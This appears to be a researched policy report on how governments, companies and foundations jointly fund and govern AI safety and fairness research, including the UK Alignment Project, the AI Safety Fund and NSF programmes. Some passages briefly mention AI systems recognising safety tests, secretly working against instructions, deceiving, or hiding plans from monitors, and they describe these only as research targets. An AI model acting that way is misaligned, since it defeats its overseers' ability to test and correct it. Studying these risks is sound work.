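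Both people who have chaired the board came from large technology companies. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft held the post until 2023. Jerremy Holland, a director of AI research at Apple, took over that year, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2023* (2024).

Companies make up less than a fifth of the Partnership on AI's partners but hold half the board seats. The other partners include universities, foundations, news organisations and campaign groups. The total number of partners grew from 104 at the end of 2022 to 119 a year later. A small rights group that joins gets access to working groups and company staff, but it shares the non-profit half of the board with more than a hundred other organisations.

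Access Now, an international digital rights group, decided that participating in the Partnership on AI was not worth its time and resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and said it had not seen the Partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society groups systematically. The two organisations' policy positions had also diverged. Access Now was campaigning for bans on facial recognition and similar tools that enable mass surveillance, which the Partnership was unlikely to support because its members include developers of such tools.

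The Partnership's governance rules are meant to stop companies from dictating its conclusions, but Access Now complained that those conclusions did not change what companies did. An equal number of board seats does little to address this complaint, because the board has no power over a member's products. It can only publish a recommendation and hope that the company's staff adopt it.

Other critics of the industry evidently see more value in membership. The 2025 list of partners still includes the American Civil Liberties Union, the AI Now Institute and Article 19, a freedom of expression group. Their presence is only modest evidence in the Partnership's favour, because the list doesn't show how much work each one does.

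### ABOUT ML and the documentation of machine-learning systems

One of the Partnership's longest-running projects is ABOUT ML, short for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles. It is a set of recommendations on what developers should write down while they build and run a machine-learning system. Researchers had already proposed several separate documents, including datasheets for training data and model cards for finished models. The Partnership's working group combined these ideas and arranged them by stage of development.

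Suppose an insurer wants a model that flags suspicious claims. A team following this approach would keep records at each stage:

1. Before collecting anything, the team writes down what the model is for, who will use it and which customers it could harm.
2. For the data, it notes where the old claims came from, whether customers agreed to this use, and who decided which claims were fraudulent. If investigators used to look harder at certain neighbourhoods, the labels will reflect that.
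3. For the model, it explains the choice of method and what the training process rewards.
4. After testing, it reports error rates for different groups of customers and the conditions under which the model does badly.
5. Once the model is in use, it names the people responsible for monitoring it, and says how customers can object and when the insurer will retrain or retire it.

The timing of the documentation matters as much as the finished document. A team that has to record customers' consent before collecting their data can still change its plans if it finds a problem, but a team that fills in the form a year later can only acknowledge it.

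Keeping good records takes engineers' time, and a full description of the data may reveal trade secrets or provide evidence for a legal claim against the company. No one can force a member to keep such records. A company could also publish a careful account of a biased model without fixing it, although outsiders would then at least know where to look for the bias.

Evidence that the project changed companies' behaviour comes mainly from the Partnership itself. Its *annual report 2022* (2023) credited its work with direct improvements in transparency and documentation. An independent check might compare the records that members and similar non-members kept before and after the recommendations appeared. The Partnership's 2024 tax return still listed ABOUT ML among its five focus areas.

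### Guidance on releasing foundation models

Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models, trained on broad data, that other developers can adapt to many purposes. Their makers cannot list every use in advance, so documentation methods designed for a single-purpose system, such as a fraud detector, are hard to apply. In October 2023 the Partnership published its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* for public comment.

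A developer using the guidance selects its model's capability and type of release, and the combination determines which recommendations apply. The capability options range from specialised models with a narrow purpose, through advanced general models, to frontier models that could go beyond anything now available. The release options include publishing the model for anyone to download, offering access through the developer's own servers, sharing it only with researchers, and keeping it in-house.

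The Partnership on AI recommended relatively few steps for a company releasing a small translation model and many more for a frontier model, including outside testing before release, monitoring afterwards and public reporting on the model's effects. It also advised developers of frontier models to begin with staged or restricted access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a dangerous use, but once people have downloaded the model, its maker cannot take it back or reliably see what they do with it.

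Developers of open models can object that restricted access favours companies that sell access. Restrictions that limit misuse can also limit safety research, because open models let university researchers examine them without asking the maker's permission. The guidance is voluntary, and developers place their own models in the capability categories, so a company that wanted fewer obligations could be tempted to classify its model as only "advanced".

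The Partnership returned to the subject in 2025 with a progress report on how model providers were documenting the effects of their models after release. The report identified obstacles and made recommendations. According to the Partnership, NIST cited it in one of its own reports. Working through NIST is a more promising way to gain influence than appealing to members' goodwill, because a recommendation that enters a federal standard can reach companies that never joined the Partnership.

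### The Partnership in 2026

According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the Partnership on AI entered its tenth year with a wider range of work and less emphasis on foundation models alone. In 2025 it published three reports on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and began a programme on AI and human relationships. It also added 13 partners, a European steering committee, a committee for companies that use AI in their business, and a standing council of outside researchers to advise on the rigour and independence of its work.

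The Partnership on AI lists no US federal agency among its partners, although it does list South Korea's AI Safety Institute and several United Nations bodies. It is therefore a private consortium that has sometimes worked with the US government, including NSF.

### NIST's consortium

At NIST, by contrast, the government was a party from the beginning. In November 2023 the agency published a notice in the Federal Register inviting organisations to join its new AI Safety Institute Consortium. Applicants sent a letter describing what they could offer. NIST was looking for:

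- expertise in subjects such as measurement, fairness, explainability and red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses
- models, data or products for use in joint work
- computing infrastructure
- space for meetings and visiting researchers

NIST required the organisations it accepted into the consortium to sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA). Those that could not legally sign one could ask for a different agreement. In February 2024 the Commerce Department announced more than 200 members, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, universities and civil society groups.

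The consortium awarded its members no research grants under these agreements, because a federal laboratory may not pay the other parties to a CRADA. Members had to pay their own staff for consortium work, though they could still win federal grants through other programmes.

This made membership a much greater burden for some than for others. A large developer could assign an engineer to a working group with little effect on its other work. A five-person charity that did the same would lose a fifth of its staff time for as long as the work lasted. NIST could accept every qualified applicant and still hear mostly from companies, because they had enough staff to send someone to each meeting.

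The consortium was a public-private partnership, but it counts as co-funding only if someone put a value on the members' contributions. Otherwise, an outsider cannot tell a member that supplied two full-time researchers from one that contributed only its name.

NIST divided the work among five groups, which covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content (text, images and sound made by AI), evaluation of models' capabilities, red-teaming, and safety and security. In these groups, experts from rival companies could discuss a shared test with each other and with NIST's staff.

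The groups' output is hard to measure. In 2024 NIST published a guide to the risks of generative AI and a report on ways to label and detect synthetic content. It also issued draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models, which it revised in January 2025. All three closely overlap with the groups' subjects. But NIST published them under its own name and also took public comments, so readers cannot separate what members contributed from what NIST's staff would have written anyway.

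NIST changed the wording of its agreements with members in 2025. It is unclear whether the five groups were still meeting in 2026, or what the consortium was called after the testing centre became CAISSI.

### A standards authority without the government

In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a considerably more ambitious consortium, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Google and OpenAI are partners in the Partnership on AI. Anthropic is not on the 2025 list of partners, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a Partnership director in 2017.

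Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind first proposed the idea of a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed in mid-September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By then, the heads of all three companies had published plans for regulating the most capable models. They all wanted independent testing before release and a single standards body, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, but they disagreed about how much power Washington should have.

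At first the companies wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled. Li Jia's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it became more involved.

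On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a standards authority for frontier AI by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, with no government oversight. Four days later, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gave the same timetable and noted that the authority's enforcement powers were still undefined. The authority does not appear to have launched yet.

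The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Its reported functions do not include funding research, but its standards could create demand for research on testing. For instance, if it required a test for hidden objectives in a model, someone would first have to develop a working test.

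The comparison with FINRA is weaker if the government is not involved. Most firms that trade securities for the public must belong to FINRA by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. A broker that dislikes a rule cannot leave and keep trading, whereas an AI developer presumably could leave a voluntary authority unless customers, insurers or the government began to require its certificates.

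The companies also had not settled who would be covered. According to Li, the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but the authority might include them later if their models passed a capability threshold that it would set itself. Some people in the industry worried that its standards would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers, who might have little say in writing them. The Partnership's rule on board seats guarantees non-profits half the votes, and NIST's consortium was open to any organisation with something useful to offer. The reports on the new authority do not describe a comparable safeguard.

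Candidates to lead the authority reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, but the companies had not yet approached everyone on their list. They also had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work, but some members of the planning group doubted that it had the resources to keep up. They wanted the authority to add its own tests to the federal ones, which would give the government a role in the scheme after all.

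## Funds pooled from several governments, companies and foundations

Suppose five donors each give £2 million to a pooled fund, which then awards twenty grants of £500,000. Each donor has in effect paid a fifth of every grant, so none can claim a particular project as its own. If one donor leaves, the next round shrinks by a fifth. A programme with only one private partner, like NSF's with Amazon, would lose all its private money if that partner left.

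The organiser of a pooled fund chooses the subject, writes the call for proposals and decides between good applications when there isn't enough money for all of them, so it can have influence well beyond its share of the funding. UK AISI, a government body, organises the Alignment Project. An independent nonprofit first ran the AI Safety Fund, and an association of AI companies now runs it. NSF organised ReDDDoT, a programme on responsible technology, in partnership with five foundations.

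### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £15 million, on 30 July 2025. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to keep them under human control. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for computing credits, and start-ups could seek private investment. The institute's own Challenge Fund has a limit of £200,000 per project, according to its *Grants* page.

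By 20 February 2026, six more backers had joined and the fund had grown to £27 million, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), according to its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. That is 21 percent of the fund and 47 percent of the £12 million added after launch.

Contribution amounts are public for only a few of the other backers. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Canada's AI Safety Institute promised up to $1 million (presumably Canadian dollars) through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, for Canadian research only. Anthropic also contributed computing, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

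| Backer | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | July 2025 | Runs the programme; no separate figure |
| UK Research and Innovation; Advanced Research and Invention Agency (both British public funders) | July 2025 | No figure |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through CIFAR | July 2025 | Up to $1 million, for research in Canada |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million in computing credits |
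| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing; no figure |
| Schmidt Sciences; Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | July 2025 | No figure |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | No figure |
| Australia's AI Safety Institute | February 2026 | No figure |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund; Sympatico Ventures | February 2026 | No figure |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | February 2026 | Helps to administer OpenAI's grant; no figure |

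It is unclear whether the £27 million includes Amazon's credits. CIFAR described them as an addition to the fund, which would make the whole package worth up to £32 million and OpenAI's share closer to 17.5 percent. Either way, at least £16 million came from backers, including the British government, that have not said how much they gave, so nobody outside the coalition can work out the leverage ratio.

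### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The first application form allowed up to 500 words for the problem and approach, 500 for the expected results and timetable, and 200 for the budget. More than 800 applications came in from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

Under the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a project had to be relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and the team had to seem capable of finishing it. The institute's staff researchers, known as Research Sponsors, judged the first applications and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then worked with a sponsor for about a month to improve its plan and budget. A separate panel assessed the full proposals, and sponsors could not sit on it, in case they favoured teams they had helped. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a selection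 board had the final decision.

The Alignment Project funded 60 projects, an overall success rate of at most 7.5 percent. Of the teams that wrote a full proposal, 59 percent succeeded. NSF funds about 11,000 of the 55,000 proposals it receives each year, or one in five, according to its *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024). The Alignment Project's overall rate is not really comparable with NSF's, because NSF applicants usually have to write a full proposal before anyone judges it.

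Nearly all the rejections therefore came at the first stage, where UK AISI's staff turned down about 700 applications. The panel and the board turned down another 41. The published timetable, which the institute wrote before it knew how many people would apply, allowed one week for the first stage. If the staff kept to it, they reviewed more than 100 applications a day.

If the fund spent the full £27 million, the grants averaged about £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, or a third of the shortlist, so the later money roughly doubled the number of winners.

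### How much say the company backers had

Amazon never saw the proposals in its programme with NSF, but the Alignment Project's guidance for its 2025 round said that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria" and that the final decisions would take these reviews into account. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were both in the coalition at the time. No public record shows whether either company scored applications or how much its scores would have counted, and the AI Security Institute did not say who would sit on the selection board.

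The guidance mentions funders' scores only at the second stage, after UK AISI's staff had cut the field to 101 projects. A company could perhaps have helped or hurt a project on that shortlist, but it would have had difficulty getting one of the 700 that the staff had already rejected funded.

OpenAI has a stronger claim to have stayed out of the selection. It said its grant did not influence the existing process and only allowed UK AISI to fund more proposals that experts had already reviewed. The dates fit this account. Applications closed in September 2025 and the institute planned to tell applicants its decisions by 19 November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February, though the two may have discussed the money earlier. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million would pay for about twelve projects.

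In some respects the Alignment Project looks more like a shared application system than a single fund, and a donor may well know which projects its money supports. Canada's contribution could go only to Canadian research. Only some funders accepted applications from companies. Universities and nonprofits received grants, whereas companies could receive equity investment. The AI Security Institute told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the funder, and that projects with venture capital might have to protect commercial information. It also recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the programme as a whole.

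Grantees own their inventions but must give the Alignment Project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Amazon had a similar licence in its programme with NSF, where it was clear who held it. It is unclear from the Alignment Project's rules for applicants whether every backer receives these rights or whether UK AISI would decide who gets them. This could determine, for example, whether OpenAI or Microsoft has to pay to use a university's patentable method of monitoring AI agents.

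#### Who set the agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defined the research subject before most of the company money arrived. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Transparency research fits if it helps people oversee a system. A study of whether lending software treats two groups of customers equally would probably not fit.

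The project also has seven outside advisers, who the AI Security Institute says "guide the direction and research focus". One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, and another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit that won one of the 60 grants. The institute promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage of review, and its guidance does not give the advisers a role in scoring applications. But the field is small, and the experts qualified to advise on it tend to work for companies or groups with an interest in the outcome.

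### What the first projects set out to do

The UK AISI announcement describes three of the projects in some detail, but only as plans, because the grants had just begun. The recommended length is six to 24 months, so a project that started in February 2026 could run until early 2028.

LawZero is building a system called Scientist AI. Part of the system tracks where each piece of web text came from and how far to trust it. A model trained this way on a forum post claiming that a drug is harmless might learn that somebody made the claim, not that it is true. Another part proposes explanations, and a separate component checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero also trains the checker to have as little tendency as possible to pursue its own goals, hoping this will leave it no reason to deceive anyone.

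The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology study how rules and information affect behaviour. They plan to apply this work to AI systems, including what a system should be able to remember. For example, an operator can erase an AI system's memory of previous safety tests so that it cannot learn to recognise the next one. Employers cannot do this with staff, so the existing economics of incentives does not cover it.

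At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford team will test an optimiser whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. The team then hopes to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. This step is the most speculative, because the two kinds of solution must differ in a way the optimiser can use.

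### The second round

In February 2026 the UK government promised a second round for that summer in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project's website also gave that date for a time. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, although the institute expects to run other academic grant schemes.

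The institute could have had several reasons. Its staff may have been busy enough with 60 projects, since grantees typically have monthly calls with a sponsor and send reports before each payment. The backers may not have offered enough new money, or the institute may have wanted to see some results first. Having sixteen backers did not guarantee an annual programme, and a research group that turned down other work to prepare for the summer would have lost several months.

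### A pool without a government

The AI Safety Fund has similar donors but no public money, so it is not a public-private partnership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in October 2023. Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The fund totals more than $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

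In April 2024, the fund began its first round by inviting particular researchers to apply. It would pay only for research on methods for testing the most capable models, and only on versions already in use, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Much of the research was therefore likely to concern the donors' own products.

In November 2024 the fund reported on its grants and said it would take more applications. It then issued open calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, and received more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published on 11 December 2025, lists 11 grantees, who were awarded more than $5 million in total. At most 11 percent of proposals were funded, and the average grant was at least $450,000, less than the Alignment Project's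 average of about $600,000.

The fund has produced some finished work. In Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, a June 2025 update, the association described two tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm:

- SecureBio, a nonprofit, wrote 322 questions about problems that arise in virology experiments, many of them with original photographs or microscope images. A developer can use them to check how much practical help its model would give to someone whose experiment had failed. The questions are available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers in the field.
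- Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and arranged them by the steps an attacker would have to take. In June 2025 the prompts were still awaiting a review of whether publishing them would itself be dangerous.

Both organisations won grants for other projects in the second round. Although the tests measure a danger without removing it, they are more immediately useful than most of the theory that the Alignment Project funds, because a developer can run either test on each new model.

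#### What changed when the companies' association took over

The Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, originally ran the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began to manage the fund itself instead of appointing another independent manager.

Meridian, which previously managed the companies' money, did not belong to them. Their own association, the Forum, now manages that money along with the foundations' money. If a researcher proposes to show that a member's safeguards are easy to defeat, the Forum controls the budget and also answers to that member. It could reject such a proposal without any corrupt decision, because its staff would know which findings members might dislike and could come to prefer less contentious subjects.

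The December 2025 awards do not show that this has happened. They include an Apollo Research project on detecting AI agents that secretly work against their instructions, and a FAR.AI project on the gap between models' safeguards and the people who attack them. Neither subject is especially comfortable for a developer. But the fund chose the topics and invited proposals while Meridian was still in charge, so the awards are weak evidence of what the Forum would choose by itself. The Forum wrote only that the review was rigorous, without naming the reviewers or mentioning the Advisory Committee that had existed in 2024.

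The plans for the rest of the money have changed more clearly. In 2024 the fund planned open calls on identifying risks, judging strategies for dealing with them, and putting protections in place, but the Forum now intends to spend what remains on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If the fund raised only slightly more than $10 million, subtracting the second round leaves less than about $5 million, and the first round used some of that. Concentrating a small sum is sensible, but it gives the Forum more control because someone has to decide what counts as a bottleneck.

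A government organiser can also make poor choices. UK AISI has its own view of which risks matter, and its staff rejected hundreds of applications without individual feedback. But members of Parliament can ask a minister to explain the institute's decisions, whereas the Forum answers mainly to its members.

### ReDDDoT, the closest American programme

In January 2024, NSF opened Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT), a pooled programme with five philanthropic partners: Siegel Family Endowment, Pivotal Ventures, the Ford Foundation, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's Fund for Strategic Innovation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Its three priorities were AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention.

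The five foundations already had a pooled fund for technology in the public interest. It gave ReDDDoT $4 million, according to Siegel Family Endowment's *Siegel Announces Partnership with New National Science Foundation Program*, which described the grant as a way to secure $16 million across NSF. The foundations gave one dollar for every three from NSF if the $16 million included their money, and one for every four if it did not. Philanthropies also provided a quarter of the planned funding for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme.

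The foundations promised annual contributions to NSF, which would then issue the grants. They took no part in reviewing proposals and did not plan to observe the panels. However, NSF could show them information about proposals it was considering funding, including reviews with the reviewers' names removed.

Although the foundations could not choose the winners, they could influence who applied. Siegel encouraged groups in its network to submit proposals, including organisations that had never sought NSF money. Companies, nonprofits, and state, local and tribal governments could all apply on the same terms as universities.

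#### What the programme funded

NSF later announced more than $18 million for 44 teams, counting each institution in a joint project separately. The list contains 37 projects: eight large ones lasting three years, 20 planning grants and nine workshops. NSF had expected to make eight to 12 large awards and 10 to 12 planning grants. It had also expected to fund two research networks, but none appears on the list.

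Four of the eight large projects have AI or language technology in their titles. Columbia, Georgetown, the University of Maryland and the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center are working on ways for people to help protect the privacy of data used to train AI. Indiana University's *Dr. Francis Tyers has received a grant from NSF agency* (2024) describes a project with Mozilla Common Voice, which works with communities to create data sets for language software. The University of California, Santa Cruz, has a planning grant to work with people who stutter on making speech recognition handle their speech better. Other grants had little to do with AI, including one on phosphorus pollution and another on treating human waste.

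ReDDDoT gave fairness a much larger place than the Alignment Project or the AI Safety Fund did, and no company contributed to ReDDDoT. AI developers joined the other two funds, which concentrated on dangerous capabilities and loss of control. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Amazon co-funded fairness research with NSF. But a company may find it easier to support research on a risk that every developer shares than on discrimination for which its own customers could sue.

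#### What became of it

NSF has archived the call. When it announced the awards, it expected to issue another call, but none appears to have followed. This matters most to the 20 teams with planning grants. NSF gave them up to $300,000 and two years to find partners and test their ideas so that they could compete for a larger award in a later round.

No US agency appears to have run a pooled fund for AI safety that combines money from companies, foundations and other governments. The AI Research Institutes have had several sponsors, but companies supported particular themes, so their money was not fully pooled. ReDDDoT shows that NSF can accept contributions from a group of donors and award the money under its own rules. NSF would find it harder to accept a contribution like Canada's, because its gift law, read literally, does not let a donor reserve money for one country's researchers.

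A week before the UK launched the Alignment Project, the White House called for similar funding, as Transformer noted. Some American researchers have since received money from the British fund instead. Researchers at American universities lead two of the three projects that UK AISI highlighted in its announcement.

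## Contributions of computing and model access instead of money

Amazon planned to spend about $10 million on fairness research with NSF. In October 2026, 11 companies promised about $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a single federal science programme, the Genesis Mission. In-kind contributions can therefore be far larger than the cash programmes, but they are much harder to value.

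### Why companies prefer to give credits

A computing credit is a prepaid balance with a cloud company. The company deducts the price of each hour of machine time researchers use. Credits for model access work the same way, except that the company charges for the amount of text its model processes and generates.

The most obvious reason for a company to give credits is that lending out idle machines costs it little more than electricity and upkeep. The company may also gain customers. Students who learn one company's cloud will probably ask for it at their first job, and a laboratory that has stored its data there has a reason to stay once the credits run out.

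Credits also give the company more control than cash. A university could spend a cash gift on a rival's machines, but credits come with the donor's terms of service. If the company gives credits directly to researchers, no money enters an agency's accounts, which avoids most of the difficulty with the Miscellaneous Receipts Act.

Researchers have reasons to accept computing and model access instead of money. Few universities own enough machines to train a large model. Companies do not sell some kinds of access that a safety researcher may need, such as a version of a chatbot without its safeguards. For these researchers, a well-designed in-kind contribution could be worth more than its stated value.

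### What a $1 million donation is worth

Suppose a cloud company gives a total of $1 million in credits to ten university teams that test whether AI agents leak private data. (The figures in this example are invented.) The company's list price is $4 an hour for one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used to train and run most AI models, so the donation covers 250,000 GPU-hours.

Large customers rarely pay list price. If they pay $2.50, the same hours would have cost a large buyer $625,000.

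The computing credits expire after a year, and research often starts late. In the fourth month, one team is still hiring a student and another is waiting for its ethics board. By the end of the year, the teams have used 70 percent of the hours, and the rest expire. Each team has also spent $10,000 of staff time adapting its software to the company's systems.

| What is measured | Calculation | Value |
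|---|---|---|
| Announced donation | 250,000 hours × $4 | $1,000,000 |
| The same hours at a large customer's price | 250,000 × $2.50 | $625,000 |
| Hours the teams actually used | 175,000 × $2.50 | $437,500 |
| Hours used, less the cost of adapting software | $437,500 − $100,000 | $337,500 |
| Company's cost if the machines would have stood idle | 175,000 × $0.60 | $105,000 |
| Company's cost if it reserved the hours and turned away paying customers | 250,000 × $2.50 | $625,000 |

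If NSF added $1 million in cash for salaries, the partners could announce a leverage ratio of 1. The ratio would be about 0.44 based on the hours used and about 0.1 based on the cost of idle machines.

The last two rows differ by a factor of six, entirely because of how busy the company is. In a slack year, credits cost the company little. When customers are waiting for GPUs, the company gives up revenue by providing credits, and it is also more tempted to make researchers wait behind paying customers. A promise to supply "up to" a certain amount allows it to do so.

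Agencies could make the figures more useful by publishing the computing hours promised and the hours used next to the dollar value. They could also ask for credits to last as long as the grant that pays the researchers. Both changes would cost very little.

The cost of depending on one supplier is harder to estimate. When the credits run out, a team has to pay the supplier's normal rates or move its data and rewrite parts of its software. Code tuned for Nvidia's chips, for example, may need substantial work before it runs well on AMD's.

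A company that contributes model access can also change or retire the model in the middle of a study. If a team finds that a chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write in dialect, and the company then withdraws that version, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Many companies' terms of service also forbid users to attack their safeguards, so a team that studies such attacks needs written permission as well as credits.

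### The National AI Research Resource pilot

The National AI Research Resource, the main American attempt to share computing among academic AI researchers, began as a plan for public funding. A federal task force proposed it in January 2023, at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide that sum. In January 2024 NSF instead launched a two-year pilot with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations.

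The agencies mostly contributed time on computers already bought with public money. NSF offered supercomputers at universities, and the Department of Energy offered its Summit supercomputer in Tennessee and a set of experimental AI machines near Chicago. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy led a separate part of the pilot for research on sensitive data, such as medical records.

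The companies' initial offers varied widely in size and purpose:

| Company | Initial offer |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in computing and software over two years |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model access for research on safety, evaluation and social effects, and up to $250,000 for universities that serve minority students |
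| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for ten researchers working on climate change |

OpenAI's $1 million, about 2 percent of the total that the first three companies offered, was the only one of these sums reserved for safety and related subjects. Microsoft's and Nvidia's contributions could also support safety projects, so at least 2 percent of the total was available for such work. That percentage is a poor measure of how researchers used what was available.

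To apply, a researcher at an American institution submits a short proposal through the pilot's website and chooses from a catalogue of machines, models and data sets. Reviewers consider whether the project fits the pilot's aims and whether the team is ready to use the resources it has requested. Teachers can also apply for resources for a class. Successful applicants receive machine time, so they still need a grant from elsewhere to pay their staff.

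The first call asked for research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In May 2024, NSF and the Department of Energy announced 35 projects, on subjects that included deepfake detection and AI safety but also medical diagnosis and new materials. All 35 received time on government-funded machines, so these first projects did not depend on the companies' credits.

By 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams. There appears to be no official count of how many worked on safety, transparency or fairness. Someone could sort the pilot's published list of projects by title, but the result would depend on how they defined those topics. It could also miss relevant work, since a team that uses AI to read chest scans may spend a month checking its model for bias without mentioning this in the title.

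In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed a permanent version of the pilot, and NSF then invited proposals for a centre to run it. The pilot's original two years ended in January 2026. It is unclear whether the centre was operating by the end of that year.

On 4 August 2026, NSF announced another way to spread the cost of computing, a $100 million programme of regional AI computing hubs that state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies are to build together. The hubs are meant to widen access to computing and data for science in general and to train people to use them. Fairness researchers could benefit, but NSF did not set aside a share for them.

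### Fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI

Equipment can avoid some of the problems with credits because it does not expire after a year. In August 2025, NSF and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, to build open models for scientists over five years. NSF committed $75 million, and Nvidia committed $77 million in computing systems and software.

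The leverage ratio was therefore 1.03, about twice the ratio for the last round of Amazon's fairness programme. This comparison favours Nvidia because Amazon gave money and Nvidia gave its own products. If supplying the products cost Nvidia half their stated value, the ratio at cost would be about 0.5, similar to Amazon's.

The Allen Institute calls its earlier OLMo language models open because it publishes their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, code and copies saved at different points during training. Many companies call a model open when they release only its weights. Each of the additional materials lets transparency researchers do something different.

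If a model answers questions less accurately when people write in African American English, a researcher with the model's weights can record its internal activity as it processes two versions of a question and look for the point where the activity diverges. With the training data, the researcher can count how often the dialect appears and in what kinds of text, perhaps mostly in song lyrics and rarely in medical text. Copies of the model saved during training show when the difference in accuracy emerged.

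With the code, the researcher can run the most convincing test, which is to add more text in the dialect, retrain the model and see whether the gap closes. Without that test, the scarcity of the dialect in the data is only a plausible explanation for the gap. Retraining a large model is expensive, so most university groups would have to run the test on a small one or ask for computing time.

Access to training data also helps researchers tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorized it. If a model solves a difficult problem, they can search the training text for the answer. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. Outside researchers can't do this when a company keeps its model's training data secret.

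Not all of the $152 million should be counted as transparency research. The project's stated purpose is to speed up science, and most of its users may want a model that reads papers or analyses data, whether or not anyone understands how it works. The institute's models have also been less capable than the best commercial ones. Behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems, such as hiding a plan from a monitor, may be absent from a fully open model or take a different form.

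Even so, the award produces models that later researchers can use without the sponsor's permission. Nvidia cannot withdraw a model that the institute has published, and researchers will still be able to repeat a study of that model in ten years. When a company instead gives credits for its own model, it can later withdraw the model, and researchers could then no longer repeat their studies of it.

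### The Genesis Mission Consortium

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. It began at the Department of Energy, and more than 15 agencies now take part, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Department of Energy (2026) says the mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

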